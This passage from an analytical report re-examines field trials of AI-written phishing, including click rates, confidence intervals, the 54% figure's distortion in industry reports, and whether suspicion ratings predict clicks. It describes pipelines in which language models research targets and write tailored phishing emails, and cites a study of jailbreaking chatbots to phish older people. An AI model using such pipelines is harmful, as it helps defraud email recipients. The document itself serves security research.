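Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the term 1/18, because only 18 people clicked on the generic email. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 1.5 by e^(1.96 × 0.23), or about 1.6, gives a 95% interval of 0.96 to 2.4. This narrowly includes 1, which would mean that tailoring made no difference. The interval is 1.2 to 3.5 for the comparison with the human-written generic email, and 1.2 to 2.5 for the comparison with both generic emails combined.

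Even the choice between clicks per email sent and clicks per email delivered affects the conclusion. Per email sent, AI-written spear phishing had 1.7 times the click rate of the AI-written generic email, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.6, which just excludes no difference. This ratio is higher than the one per email delivered because fewer of the generic emails arrived. Outdated addresses don't explain this well. Among people without public information, 79% of the AI-written generic emails arrived, compared with 88% of the human-written ones, even though emails were assigned to addresses at random. Something about the AI-written email, or how the server sent it, probably affected delivery.

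### Where 2.74 and 2.4 come from

The paper also gives the increase more precisely, as 2.74 times. This matches the click rate for all spear phishing divided by the rate for all generic phishing:

(354/3,276) / (144/3,653) = 2.74

The 354 clicks include the 24 on human-written spear phishing, so the figure combines the AI's results with those of a much more successful human. The version that Czybik and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026 still includes the 2.74 and 10.0% figures.

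*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, gives two figures. Its introduction describes AI-generated phishing as three times as effective as generic phishing, while its text says that tailored AI emails had 2.4 times the click rate. It doesn't specify which generic email it means, but the tailored AI emails' 10.0% divided by the human-written generic email's 4.1% is 2.4. The paper also gives 2.4 for human-written spear phishing against AI-written spear phishing (24.2% divided by 10.0%), so the institute may have confused the two comparisons. Neither calculation corrects for the difference between people with and without public information.

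No ratio from this trial isolates the effect of personal details, because recipients were assigned at random to emails that also told different stories. A lecturer might click on a conference invitation and ignore a password notice even if neither mentioned anything personal. A cleaner test would be to send the same conference invitation with and without the personal details. The confidence intervals also don't account for the use of only one email in each generic condition. Another survey invitation from GPT-4o could have done much better or worse.

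### Why the human did better

The comparison between AI-written and human-written spear phishing is fairer. Both kinds of email used the same information and senders and covered similar topics, and people with public information were randomly assigned to receive one or the other. The click rate for the human-written emails was 2.3 times the rate for the AI-written ones, with an interval from 1.6 to 3.4. Chance differences between the recipients are unlikely to explain this result, but it depends on the skill of one person who specialises in phishing research.

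The AI was also far from the best available. The researchers ran small models on their own hardware to protect privacy and to imitate an attacker who avoids online services. The model that extracted facts from web pages had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the models that wrote the profiles and emails had 14 billion. Small models often produced badly structured emails, so the researchers had to train the email-writing model on invented examples from GPT-4o.

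The 10% click rate is therefore evidence of what small models could do with five web pages, and stronger models might do better. Czybik and colleagues attribute most of the AI's shortfall to the quality of the profiles. In a small test, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models, but nobody measured whether emails based on the better profiles got more clicks. The larger GPT-4o wrote the generic email, and the gain from tailoring might have been larger if GPT-4o had written the tailored emails too.

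The researchers treat the AI's result as a lower bound for more advanced models and the human's result as an upper bound. The lower bound is plausible for a similar campaign at the same university, though a stronger model could still choose worse stories. The upper bound has little basis, because the human had seven minutes per email, and a model that reads more pages or makes fewer mistakes about people could do better.

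The AI was already much cheaper per click. Producing emails for all 4,010 people with public information cost about $100 in computing time and $20 in search fees, or $0.03 each, excluding the cost of developing the system and sending the emails. With about one click for every ten emails, each click cost around $0.30 and took seven and a half minutes of computing, compared with 29 minutes of the human's time. An attacker who needs one particular person's password might still write by hand, but one who would accept any account at the university would get many more clicks from the AI for the same money.

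The exemption from the spam filter probably didn't inflate these results much, because the university's filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them. A security team could still have blocked the campaign once it noticed the recurring sender names.

### Why people with long profiles clicked least

In Braunschweig, the people with the most detailed profiles were the least likely to click, although one might expect an email to be more convincing when the attacker knows more about the target. The researchers divided people into three groups by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in their AI-written profiles. The generic column combines the two generic emails.

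| Length of profile | AI-written spear phishing | Generic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 476 tokens | 12.7% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| 477 to 656 tokens | 12.1% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| More than 656 tokens | 6.3% | 5.5% | 1.2 |

The drop from about 12% to 6% is far too large to be due to chance. If people with long profiles were simply more careful, they should also have clicked less on generic phishing than people with short profiles, but the two groups clicked on it at the same rate. That comparison is weak evidence, since each generic rate rests on only 10 to 12 clicks.

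Czybik and colleagues instead suggest that the models made poor use of long profiles. They compared the wording of the web pages, the profiles and the emails. When the models had little information, they reused much of the original vocabulary and wrote short emails closely tied to a few facts. When they had more, they paraphrased and drifted away from the subject. With long profiles, 70% of emails shared hardly any of their most frequent words with the profile, compared with 65% with short profiles and 62% with medium-length ones.

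These differences seem too small to explain why the click rate halved. The emails reused 17% of the tokens in long profiles and 18% of those in the others. At those rates, an email would reuse about 119 tokens from a 700-token profile and 72 from a 400-token profile, so the emails based on long profiles may have contained more personal material. The researchers also compared whole groups and did not show that, among people with equally long profiles, emails that stayed closer to the profile got more clicks.

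A long profile also doesn't necessarily contain much useful information. The researchers measured the length of what the model wrote, which could include repetition or facts about someone else with a similar name. Such errors could make a detailed-looking email less convincing, which would fit the complaints about wrong details in the survey by Francia and colleagues.

Another possibility is that people with long profiles are often established academics, who have learned to ignore the many unsolicited invitations they receive. The generic emails can't rule this out because they were about passwords and a staff survey, and someone wary of unknown conference organisers might be as likely as anyone else to respond to a password notice. To separate these explanations, researchers could take people with long profiles and randomly give the model either the full profile or only two or three checked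 facts. If the emails based on fewer facts got more clicks, the way the models handle information would be at least partly responsible.

### GPT-4 against a professional writer

The Braunschweig trial varied the author, the story and the tailoring all at once. Bethany and colleagues kept the story the same, which makes their trial a better test of whether AI writes more effective phishing than a human. GPT-4 and a professional with a background in communications received the same instructions for three emails: a supervisor's request for information about professional development, an offer of solar eclipse glasses, and a job offer. The researchers lightly edited the human's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation, but preserved the writing style.

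| Story | AI-written: clicked | Human-written: clicked | AI's lead, in percentage points (95% interval) | AI-written: entered data | Human-written: entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.3% | 21.7% | −0.3 (−3.3 to 2.6) | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| Eclipse glasses | 10.3% | 6.7% | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.7) | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Job offer | 4.8% | 4.5% | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| All | 12.2% | 10.9% | 1.2 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 5.4% | 4.8% |

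The AI's overall lead in clicks has a test statistic of 1.84, below the 1.96 required by a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, although the paper marks it as statistically significant. The lead also comes almost entirely from the eclipse email. For the other two stories combined, the click rates were 13.0% for GPT-4 and 13.1% for the professional.

The eclipse result is unlikely to be due to chance, and it was even clearer among the university's supervisors, of whom 17.6% clicked on the AI-written version and 9.8% on the human-written one. But it compares only two emails, and the professional may have written an unusually weak one, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 is generally better at exploiting current events. The editing also removed some of the choices that might distinguish a good writer from a bad one, such as how personal or urgent to make a message.

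Hoxhunt sells phishing training, so it has an interest in how dangerous AI phishing appears. It reports that its own specialists and ChatGPT each had an afternoon to write from the same brief, and that it sent four human-written and four AI-written emails to 53,127 users in more than 100 countries. Using four pairs partly avoids the problem of relying on a single pair, but four is still few, however many people receive them. Hoxhunt's users also get simulated phishing as part of their training, so they may be more alert than other employees.

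The click rates in the trial by Bethany and colleagues are hard to compare with those from Braunschweig because its emails seemed to come from inside the university. They imitated lateral phishing, in which an attacker sends messages from a colleague's hijacked account. The 34 people who entered data and then answered the questionnaire gave an average score of 4.77 out of 5 to the statement that the internal address had influenced their decision to trust the email. An outside attacker would have to break into an account first to get the same advantage.

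Employees still clicked on the emails even though the university ran phishing exercises every month and sent warnings about scams every week. Student workers clicked on 14.1% of the emails, compared with 11.6% for faculty and researchers. Even IT and information security staff clicked on 13.4%, but that group had only 201 people, so its true rate could easily be below the university's average of 11.5%.

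### The same method at three companies

Each university was a single workplace, and a method can perform differently elsewhere, as a 2024 trial at three companies in Central Europe shows. The researchers used GPT-3.5, an older model, to find a topic in each company's public posts and write an invitation to a staff survey about it. They added images and logos by hand. Other employees received a warning, designed by the researchers, that their account was blocked. Both emails led to a fake login page.

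At a financial company with about 1,500 employees, 21.2% of those sent the survey invitation clicked, compared with 2.1% for the account warning. One in ten of those sent the invitation also submitted their login details. At a manufacturer with more than 30,000 employees, the warning drew more clicks than the invitation, 5.3% compared with 2.8%. At a small hospitality company, 8 of 18 people clicked on the invitation and 2 of 21 on the warning, but these groups are too small for a meaningful percentage.

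Czybik and colleagues say this trial found click rates above 30%. That is correct for the financial company if we count only people who opened the email (125 of 397, or 31.5%), but the rate was 21.2% across all 589 emails sent. Czybik and colleagues also list 36,699 participants for the trial, which is the number of survey invitations and account warnings combined. A further 34,610 emails contained a QR code instead of a button.

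Combining the companies' results would also be misleading, because 97% of the AI-written emails went to the manufacturer. Overall, 3.4% clicked on the AI-written invitation and 5.2% on the human-written warning, but the AI figure mostly reflects that one company. The totals hide the AI-written email's much higher click rate at the financial company.

The reason for the reversal is unclear. The two larger companies both ran regular phishing simulations and marked these emails as coming from outside, so neither precaution explains it. However, the manufacturer trained employees for their specific roles, while the financial company gave everyone the same course. A survey topic drawn from public posts may also have suited most people at a company of 1,500 better than factory and office staff around the world. Because the survey and the warning used different pretexts, the trial cannot show whether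 GPT-3.5 wrote better phishing emails than the researchers did at one company and worse ones at the other.

### Tailoring to the company or to the person

A trial at a professional services firm suggests that phishing tailored to a company, as the survey invitations were, can be effective without details about individual employees. In *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Brachten (2025) used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to write simulated phishing emails with details about the organisation or about the individual employee. Employees clicked and submitted login details significantly more often than they had with earlier generic emails. Unexpectedly, details about the organisation led to more submissions than details about the individual. Brachten suggests that very personal emails may arouse suspicion.

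This agrees with the Braunschweig finding that more information about a person doesn't always help. An employer's current project is relevant to many people, and an attacker is less likely to be wrong about it than about one person's current responsibilities.

Brachten found no significant difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, though the trial may have been too small to detect one. If the two did perform equally well, a stronger model may add little when the information is already accurate, as it should be when it comes from company records. A better model could help more with the harder task in Braunschweig, where the models had to work out from web pages who the target was.

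The comparison with generic phishing is less reliable because the thesis used a historical benchmark instead of a control group. Utrecht University's *Welcome to our study on Generative AI effectiveness in email*, a page for participants that names the consulting firm KPMG as a partner, describes a stronger design that randomly assigns people to receive a generic or a personalised email. The page also mentions phishing and lets employees opt out, so those who read it may have been more careful.

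Another master's thesis, by Nathan Sniegowski at Marquette University (2025), reports a larger study than the Braunschweig trial. Czybik and colleagues list it as a study of generic AI-written phishing with 23,743 participants. According to their summary, it found that emails from specially trained models often appear more credible because they fit the context and are well written. The summary doesn't include a click rate.

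### Click rates side by side

The table's click rates are percentages of emails delivered for Braunschweig, emails sent for the companies, and recipients for Bethany and colleagues. Only the trial by Bethany and colleagues gave the AI and the human the same stories in every comparison, while the topics in the Braunschweig spear phishing were only similar. The generic row for Braunschweig includes only people about whom public information was available.

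| Trial | Design | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues, spear phishing | Individual emails from outside senders | 10.4% of 3,177 | 24.2% of 99 |
| Czybik and colleagues, generic | Survey invitation (AI) or password notice (human) | 6.8% of 264 | 4.9% of 283 |
| Bethany and colleagues | Three shared stories from inside senders | 12.2% of 4,477 | 10.9% of 4,652 |
| Hospitality company | Survey invitation (AI) or account warning (human) | 8 of 18 people | 2 of 21 people |
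| Financial company | Same two stories | 21.2% of 589 | 2.1% of 567 |
| Manufacturer | Same two stories | 2.8% of 17,753 | 5.3% of 17,751 |

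## What does the 54% click rate for AI-written phishing show?

The 54% click rate, the most quoted figure about AI-written phishing, comes from a trial by Heiding and colleagues in which 14 of 26 volunteers clicked on emails that an AI tool had tailored to them. An email written by human experts had the same click rate. Many reports leave out that result and compare the AI only with an ordinary scam email, which had a 12% click rate. The trial shows that a well-targeted email can get far more clicks than an ordinary scam email, but it is too small to show whether AI or human experts write more effective phishing emails.

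### Four groups of about 25 people

The researchers posted the first version of their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, in November 2024. A journal published the final version, with the same click rates, in February 2026.

The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers on and around university campuses and through messages to university email groups. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work, and they expected marketing emails, not phishing. About half worked or studied in technology, the life sciences or healthcare. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of four groups.

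| Group | Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | An old scam email, lightly adapted | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | One shared invitation to a research project | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI | A different email for each person | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | The same, with edits by the researchers | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

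The counts are inferred from the paper's percentages. In one place the paper lists the two AI groups as 25 and 26 people, but its click rates fit only if the sizes are 26 and 25, in that order.

The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small groups:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

In the AI group, 14 of 26 volunteers clicked. The 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) runs from 35% to 71%, so the true click rate among people like these volunteers could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

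The AI tool used GPT-4o to search the web for information about each volunteer, usually stopping after two to five sources, and write a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, then wrote an email based on the profile. Nobody edited the emails, but the model followed long instructions that the researchers had refined through extensive testing, so the "fully automated" phishing still relied on human expertise.

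In the group with human help, two researchers could correct the profile or the email. They changed 8% of the profiles and 48% of the emails, and three-quarters of the email changes were minor, such as replacing a word or two. The two AI groups therefore received very similar emails, so it isn't surprising that their click rates were almost the same.

### Did the AI match the experts?

According to the first version's abstract, the AI performed "on par with human experts". The observed difference was 0.3 percentage points, but its 95% interval extends about 26 points in either direction, so the data are compatible with either the AI or the experts doing much better.

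The researchers had calculated that they needed 100 to 125 participants to detect a large effect, such as the gap between the AI email and the scam email. A trial would need roughly 375 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller true difference, such as 54% versus 64%.

The experts also had a different task, which was to write one email for their whole group. The email was an invitation from a supposed researcher at a well-known university to join an interdisciplinary project, and its only personal detail was the recipient's name. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that it worked because all the recipients were students or academics, and that it would probably fail with a more varied audience. In the Braunschweig trial, the human writer had the same information about each person as the AI and got more than twice the AI's click rate. The two results don't conflict, because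 only the Braunschweig trial had a human writing for individuals.

The volunteers noticed the difference in tailoring. In both AI groups, about 40% of those who explained their reaction said personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. Yet the extra personalisation didn't produce visibly more clicks than a good general invitation.

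A formatting mistake further complicates the comparison. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended past the intended phrase to cover the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of the 11 people who received these emails clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who received the email as planned. If the mistake led more people to click, the experts' email would have had a click rate closer to 38% than 54% without it, and the AI-written emails may have drawn more clicks. This is possible, since Zhuo and colleagues found that a link's format can more than double the click rate. But a gap this large between such small groups would arise by chance about one time in eight.

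The trial also allows a rare comparison between language models' verdicts and real clicks on the same emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 emails from the two AI groups as suspicious, even though it had written them, while GPT-4o flagged only 15%. Of the 51 recipients, 28 clicked.

### A ratio that rests on three clicks

The claim that AI makes phishing 4.5 times as effective comes from dividing 54% by 12%. With the exact counts, the ratio is 4.7, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 14. The AI emails almost certainly did better than the scam email, but this trial can't establish by how much. The ratio would have fallen to 3.5 if one more person had clicked on the scam email and risen to 7 if one fewer had.

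The control email differed somewhat from ordinary spam. It advertised a research workshop, which had some relevance to a university audience, and the researchers toned down its text until email programs stopped blocking it. They had expected fewer than 5% of people to click it. Spam filters would have blocked many copies of the original version, so the AI's advantage per email sent could be larger than the trial suggests. A different control email could also have raised or lowered the ratio.

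### How the experts disappeared

Microsoft (2025) brought the figure to a wider audience in its *Digital Defense Report 2025*, reporting that AI-automated phishing emails achieved click-through rates of 54%, "compared to 12% for standard attempts". The passage doesn't mention the human experts, the number of participants or that they were volunteers. Microsoft cites the 2024 version of the study, but in a note to a later sentence about profits, so readers could easily assume that the click rates came from Microsoft's own data.

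A graphic summary of the report, Microsoft's *AI's double-edged influence* (2025), makes that misunderstanding more likely. It repeats the two percentages without citing the study, and its endnote says that, unless otherwise stated, all data come from Microsoft's incident response team and cover the year to June 2025. A reader would therefore conclude that Microsoft had observed a 54% click rate in real attacks.

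Other companies and news outlets repeated the comparison but changed its meaning slightly. WatchGuard's *AI-Generated Phishing Achieves a 54% Click Rate*, a blog post from a security company, credits Microsoft but describes the single scam email as "traditional campaigns". The headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* continues with "than human ones", which contradicts the trial, because the human experts did as well as the AI.

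The software company Kaseya used the figure in its 2026 email security report, released in March, according to KBI.Media's *Kaseya Report Highlights Impact of AI on Cyber Security Threat Landscape* (2026). ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* summarises the Kaseya report and gives the click rates as 54% for AI-generated phishing and 12% for "standard malicious messages". The article names neither the original study nor the experts, so the result from 26 volunteers looks like a general fact about AI-written phishing.

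Phishing emails written by human experts also got a 54% click rate, while ordinary scam emails got 12%. The AI and the experts both tailored their emails to the recipients, which probably explains most of the gap. The AI's clearer advantage was in saving labour. The researchers took about 34 minutes to research and write an individual email by hand, while the automated process cost about four cents per email and needed no human time.

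### The claim of 50 times the profit

Microsoft also repeats the study's estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. This figure comes from an economic model, since the volunteers lost no money. The model's hourly profit works out as:

profit per hour = emails per hour × (click rate × conversion rate × $136 − cost per email) − hourly wage

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that bring in money, and $136 is an industry estimate of what an attacker earns from a successful attack. Because reliable conversion rates for phishing are scarce, Heiding and colleagues borrowed rates from legitimate marketing, with a middle value of 2.35%. At US wages, phishing with the AI makes an estimated profit of about $66 an hour, while phishing by human experts loses about $31 an hour.

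Almost all of this difference comes from the time per email, one minute for the AI and 30 for the experts. But the experts' 54% came from a single email sent to 24 people. The model therefore combines the click rate of a shared email with the labour cost of writing a new one for every recipient. If the 30 minutes are spread over the 24 recipients, the experts make a profit of about $48 an hour.

Even after that correction, AI still has an advantage with a varied audience, because one shared email wouldn't suit everyone. But the size of the advantage depends heavily on how many people one good human-written email can work for, which the trial didn't measure.

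### The 2023 study and its ranges

An earlier trial, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), found that phishing emails written with human expertise were much more effective than those written by GPT-4. The researchers recruited 112 students and asked about their hobbies, the brands they bought and the newsletters they received. The answers had little in common, so all four groups received a gift card offer for the same coffee chain.

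The first email was an existing scam, and GPT-4 wrote the second. The third followed the V-Triad, a set of rules for making phishing credible and relevant. Arun Vishwanath, one of the researchers, had published these rules in a book. GPT-4 wrote the fourth email using the same rules.

| Email | Click rate, everyone | Click rate, active participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scam | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
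| Human, using the V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with the V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

News reports and later papers often give these results as ranges, such as 30–44% for GPT-4. The lower figure is the click rate for everyone in the group, and the higher one leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered a follow-up message, so the ranges aren't confidence intervals. Only 77 of the 112 participants answered that message, though they had to answer it to collect their reward, and the researchers suspected that the others rarely checked their email. GPT-4's range would fit a group of 27 in which 8 people clicked, 10 others answered the follow-up and 9 did neither (8/27 is 30% and 8/18 is 44%).

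The lower figure may understate how persuasive an email was, because some people never saw it. The higher figure probably overstates it, because everyone who clicked counts as active, while anyone who recognised the email as phishing and then ignored the follow-up is left out.

Which email did better also depends on which participants are counted. The human-written email had a click rate 26 percentage points higher than the combination of GPT-4 and the V-Triad among all participants, but two points lower among active participants. The paper's statement that the combined approach did as well as the human one or better is true only for active participants, a count that leaves out almost half of the combined group.

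In every group, participants who didn't click received the same email again three days later, which gave them a second chance to fall for it. The emails in every group also had a footer saying that they were part of a university study and hadn't come from the coffee chain. Only one participant mentioned the footer, so most probably hadn't read it.

AI-written phishing emails did much worse than experts' emails in the 2023 trial and equally well a year later, but this change isn't a clear measure of AI's progress. Better models may have contributed, but the task also changed. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote one offer for a whole group, whereas the later tool researched each person. The click rate for the experts' emails also fell, from at least 69% to 54%, which better AI can't explain.

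The researchers' own scores also suggest that the AI emails improved. The researchers would have left 71% of the 2024 emails unchanged, compared with 25% of the 2023 emails. However, all the 2023 percentages are multiples of 25, so they may be based on as few as four emails.

### A test on older people

In 2025, Heiding worked with Reuters to test AI-written phishing on 108 unpaid older volunteers. International Finance reports that the volunteers came from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state.

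Reporters used chatbots to write several dozen emails, then picked the nine that seemed most likely to work, as a criminal group might. About 11% of the volunteers clicked (about 12 people, with a 95% interval from roughly 6% to 18%), according to Carrier Management (2025), which republished the Reuters report. Five of the nine emails drew clicks, two written by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. The emails by ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. The researchers hadn't designed the test to compare the chatbots, and there were too few clicks to tell us much about them.

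Heiding and Lermen (2025) report in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that AI-written emails "successfully compromised" 11% of participants. In this test, a compromise meant a click, and nobody took money or banking details. One participant, an 85-year-old retired doctor, clicked a link about a discount scheme and couldn't explain why, since he didn't need a discount. He had come much closer to real harm the previous Christmas, when he gave his card details to a scammer who told him he owed delivery fees. His bank blocked the $200 charge.

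The test of older volunteers included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI made a difference. The AI tailored each student's email to their work and interests, and 54% of the students clicked. The older volunteers received emails written for older people in general, so their lower click rate doesn't show that older people are harder to fool than students.

### Why volunteers and employees need separate scales

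The Reuters report compares the 11% with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of simulated phishing emails. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 11% is a share of people and the 5.8% is a share of emails. The older volunteers had agreed to receive several emails each. If each received three and nobody clicked twice, they would have clicked on under 4% of the emails, which is below the employees' rate instead of almost double it.

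Even with the same base, volunteers differ from employees in ways that affect clicks. People who join a study after seeing a flyer or a recruitment email have shown that they respond to invitations from strangers. In the 54% trial, the experts then sent the volunteers another invitation to take part in research. The volunteers also expected personalised emails from the study, while the employees in Braunschweig had received a warning about phishing.

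The volunteers also made the attacker's research easier by stating their affiliation and field, which helped the AI tool find the right person even when the name was common. In Braunschweig, an attacker who started with only an email address found nothing about almost half of the employees. The 54% click rate doesn't reflect such failures because the volunteers had identified themselves to the researchers.

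A comparison with Braunschweig employees who had public information online suggests that no single multiplier would convert volunteers' click rates into employees' rates. The volunteers' click rate was about 2 times as high for generic phishing, 2.2 times for human-written targeted phishing and 5.2 times for AI-written targeted phishing. The ratio for generic phishing is based on only three volunteers' clicks, and the ratio for AI-written phishing may partly reflect the stronger models used in the volunteer trial. To separate the effect of the audience from that of the emails, researchers would have to send the same emails to volunteers and to employees who hadn't signed up for a study.

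## How well do ordinary people's suspicion ratings predict clicks?

Ordinary people's suspicion ratings seem to predict clicks, but only weakly. Among 84 phishing emails, those that students rated less suspicious had drawn slightly more clicks from real targets. Someone who used the ratings to pick the more effective of two emails would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true link may be stronger, since each email had gone to only about 40 people. The link may be weaker for AI-written emails, which nobody seems to have tested this way.

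### Eighty-four emails, rated and sent

In *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)* (Hakim, Ebner and colleagues, 2020), 97 students at the University of Arizona rated emails from 1 (definitely safe) to 4 (definitely suspicious). Each student saw 160 emails, half of them phishing, and knew the aim was to classify them correctly. They got 62% right. The lowest-rated phishing email scored 1.46 on average, almost the same as the lowest-rated harmless email (1.38).

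The researchers had click data from real inboxes for 84 of the phishing emails, because members of the team had sent them in an earlier experiment, the Phishing Internet Task. Its 158 participants believed they had joined a study of internet use. They received one fake email a day for 21 days while a browser plugin recorded their clicks, and each email went to 37 to 42 people. In the later study, each student saw 40 of the 84 emails, so about 46 students rated each one.

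Hakim and colleagues ranked the emails by average suspicion and by click rate, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A rank correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.22, so less suspicious emails tended to get more clicks. The p-value was 0.048, meaning that if ratings and clicks were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance in about one test in twenty. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.41 to just below zero.

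Forty of the 84 emails got no clicks. On average, the students rated these as more suspicious than the 44 that got at least one click (p = 0.04). This comparison uses the same ratings and clicks as the correlation, so it isn't independent evidence.

The negative correlation and the comparison of clicked and unclicked emails both show that the less suspicious emails were more effective. One figure caption in the paper wrongly describes the more suspicious emails as more effective. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, repeat the mistake when they mention this result.

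### Choosing between two emails

A correlation of −0.22 means that suspicion ratings account for about 5% of the variation in the emails' click ranks (0.22 squared). What that is worth depends on the decision. Suppose a security team has two draft emails for a training exercise and wants to use the more dangerous one. A panel gives the first an average suspicion rating of 2.1 and the second 2.9, so the team picks the first. If ratings and click rates both follow a bell curve, the chance that this rule picks the right email is:

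chance of being right = 1/2 + arcsin(0.22)/π ≈ 0.57

If the team faced 100 such choices, it would get about 57 right. Tossing a coin would get about 50 right, so recruiting a panel and collecting ratings would add about seven correct choices.

Suspicion ratings predict clicks better when the two emails being compared have very different ratings. If one is from the least suspicious tenth of a large collection and the other is from the most suspicious tenth, the chance of correctly predicting which gets more clicks rises to about 71%. A panel can therefore help weed out unconvincing emails, but it's a poor way to choose between two convincing ones.

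These percentages are approximate because the real click rates did not follow a bell curve. Forty emails had a click rate of zero, so 780 of the 3,486 possible pairs were ties, with no higher click rate to predict.

### Why the true link may be stronger

An email's click rate among 40 people is a rough estimate of how it would do in a large campaign. According to TED's *Why we fall for phishing emails* (2020), 43% of the participants in the field experiment clicked at least once and 11.9% clicked more than once. That is about 68 people, 19 of whom clicked at least twice, so there were at least 87 clicks on roughly 3,300 emails. The typical click rate was about 2.6%, or about one click for each email sent to 40 people.

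With so few clicks, luck matters a great deal. If all 84 emails had been equally effective, about 29 of them would still have drawn no clicks. If two emails would fool 5% and 2.5% of people in a large campaign, and each is sent to only 40 people, the more effective email gets more clicks just 61% of the time. They tie 21% of the time and the less effective one gets more clicks 18% of the time, so even a judge who knew the true rates would often look wrong.

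Statisticians can estimate how strong a correlation would be without this noise. They need the reliability of each measure, which is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between the emails. For click rates, it is also the correlation we would expect if researchers sent the same emails to two separate groups of 40 similar people. The correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of ratings × reliability of click rates)

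The ratings are probably quite reliable because each email's rating is an average over about 46 students. Even if two students' ratings of the same emails correlated at only 0.15, the averages would have a reliability of 46 × 0.15 / (1 + 45 × 0.15), or about 0.89, so we will assume a reliability of 0.9.

- If the reliability of the click rates is 0.5, the corrected correlation is −0.22 / √(0.9 × 0.5), or −0.33. The chance of picking the better of two emails rises to 61%.
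- If the reliability of the click rates is only 0.25, the corrected correlation is −0.22 / √(0.9 × 0.25), or −0.46, and the chance rises to 65%.

The first case is probably closer to the truth. The negative binomial, a standard model for counts, gives a reliability of 0.47 when fitted to 87 clicks and 40 unclicked emails. Since 87 is a minimum, the real reliability could be somewhat higher and the correction smaller.

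A security team that wants to predict an email's true click rate should correct the correlation for noise in the old click data but not for errors in the ratings, because any real panel it uses will make errors too. With a panel as large as the one in Arizona, the relevant correlation is −0.22 / √0.5, or −0.31.

The correction doesn't make the evidence stronger, because it would enlarge a chance correlation just as it would a real one. It also widens the confidence interval along with the estimate. The interval ran from −0.41 to almost zero before the correction and from −0.61 to almost zero after it.

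### Why it might not carry over

The result could be a fluke. It only just reached statistical significance, and results like that tend to shrink when other researchers repeat the study. Hakim and colleagues call the effect relatively small and say it needs replication, and they published their materials so that others could try. There seems to be no published replication. If the true correlation were exactly −0.22, a replication with the same sample size would have only a 50% chance of reaching significance.

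The students' average age was under 19, while 58 of the 158 people who received the emails were between 62 and 89. This mismatch may have weakened the correlation, in which case a panel that resembled the targets would predict clicks better. But students on a psychology course may agree with one another more than a mixed group would, which would make their average ratings look more reliable than those of most panels.

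People asked to judge emails may also notice things they would overlook in their own inboxes. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* describes tests of the same security warning in a role-play and in a live phishing experiment. In the live experiment, 48.9% of the 94 people who opened the email without the warning clicked, compared with 37.2% of the 86 who saw the warning. This gap was smaller than in the role-play, and the groups were small enough that it could be due to chance. If warnings generally matter less in real inboxes, raters will give too much weight to the visible signs of fraud.

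That is a particular problem for AI-written phishing, because the 84 phishing emails contained the kinds of flaws that language models remove. Hakim and colleagues rewrote them to make 84 harmless emails for comparison. They corrected the grammar, clumsy syntax, informal language and aggressive tone, but kept the topic, supposed sender and requested action. The students found the rewritten emails less suspicious.

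The students' ratings suggest that a crude phishing email would look safer if an attacker asked a language model to tidy it up. But the researchers sent only the crude versions to real targets, so nobody knows whether tidying them would have produced more clicks.

Removing the flaws could also make ratings less useful for ranking emails, if part of the −0.22 correlation came from bad writing that both raised suspicion and put targets off. If the average ratings of AI-written emails were only half as spread out and nothing else changed, the expected correlation would fall from −0.22 to about −0.11, and the chance of picking the better of two emails would fall to 54%. But spelling mistakes might instead have distracted the students from what drives clicks, such as the story, in which case ratings might predict clicks better without them.

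### Do people who do well on the test click less?

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also examined whether the suspicion test predicts which people click. They sent their 182 Florida volunteers 60 simulated phishing emails over 30 days, then gave them a short form of the test with 20 phishing and 20 harmless emails. People who did better on the test were less susceptible to the simulated phishing emails, with a correlation of −0.21 (95% interval from about −0.34 to −0.07).

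Although this is almost the same number as in the Arizona study, it describes a different relationship. The Arizona researchers used the average suspicion that each email aroused. The Florida researchers instead scored how well each person could tell phishing from harmless mail:

d′ = z(share of phishing emails called suspicious) − z(share of harmless emails called suspicious)

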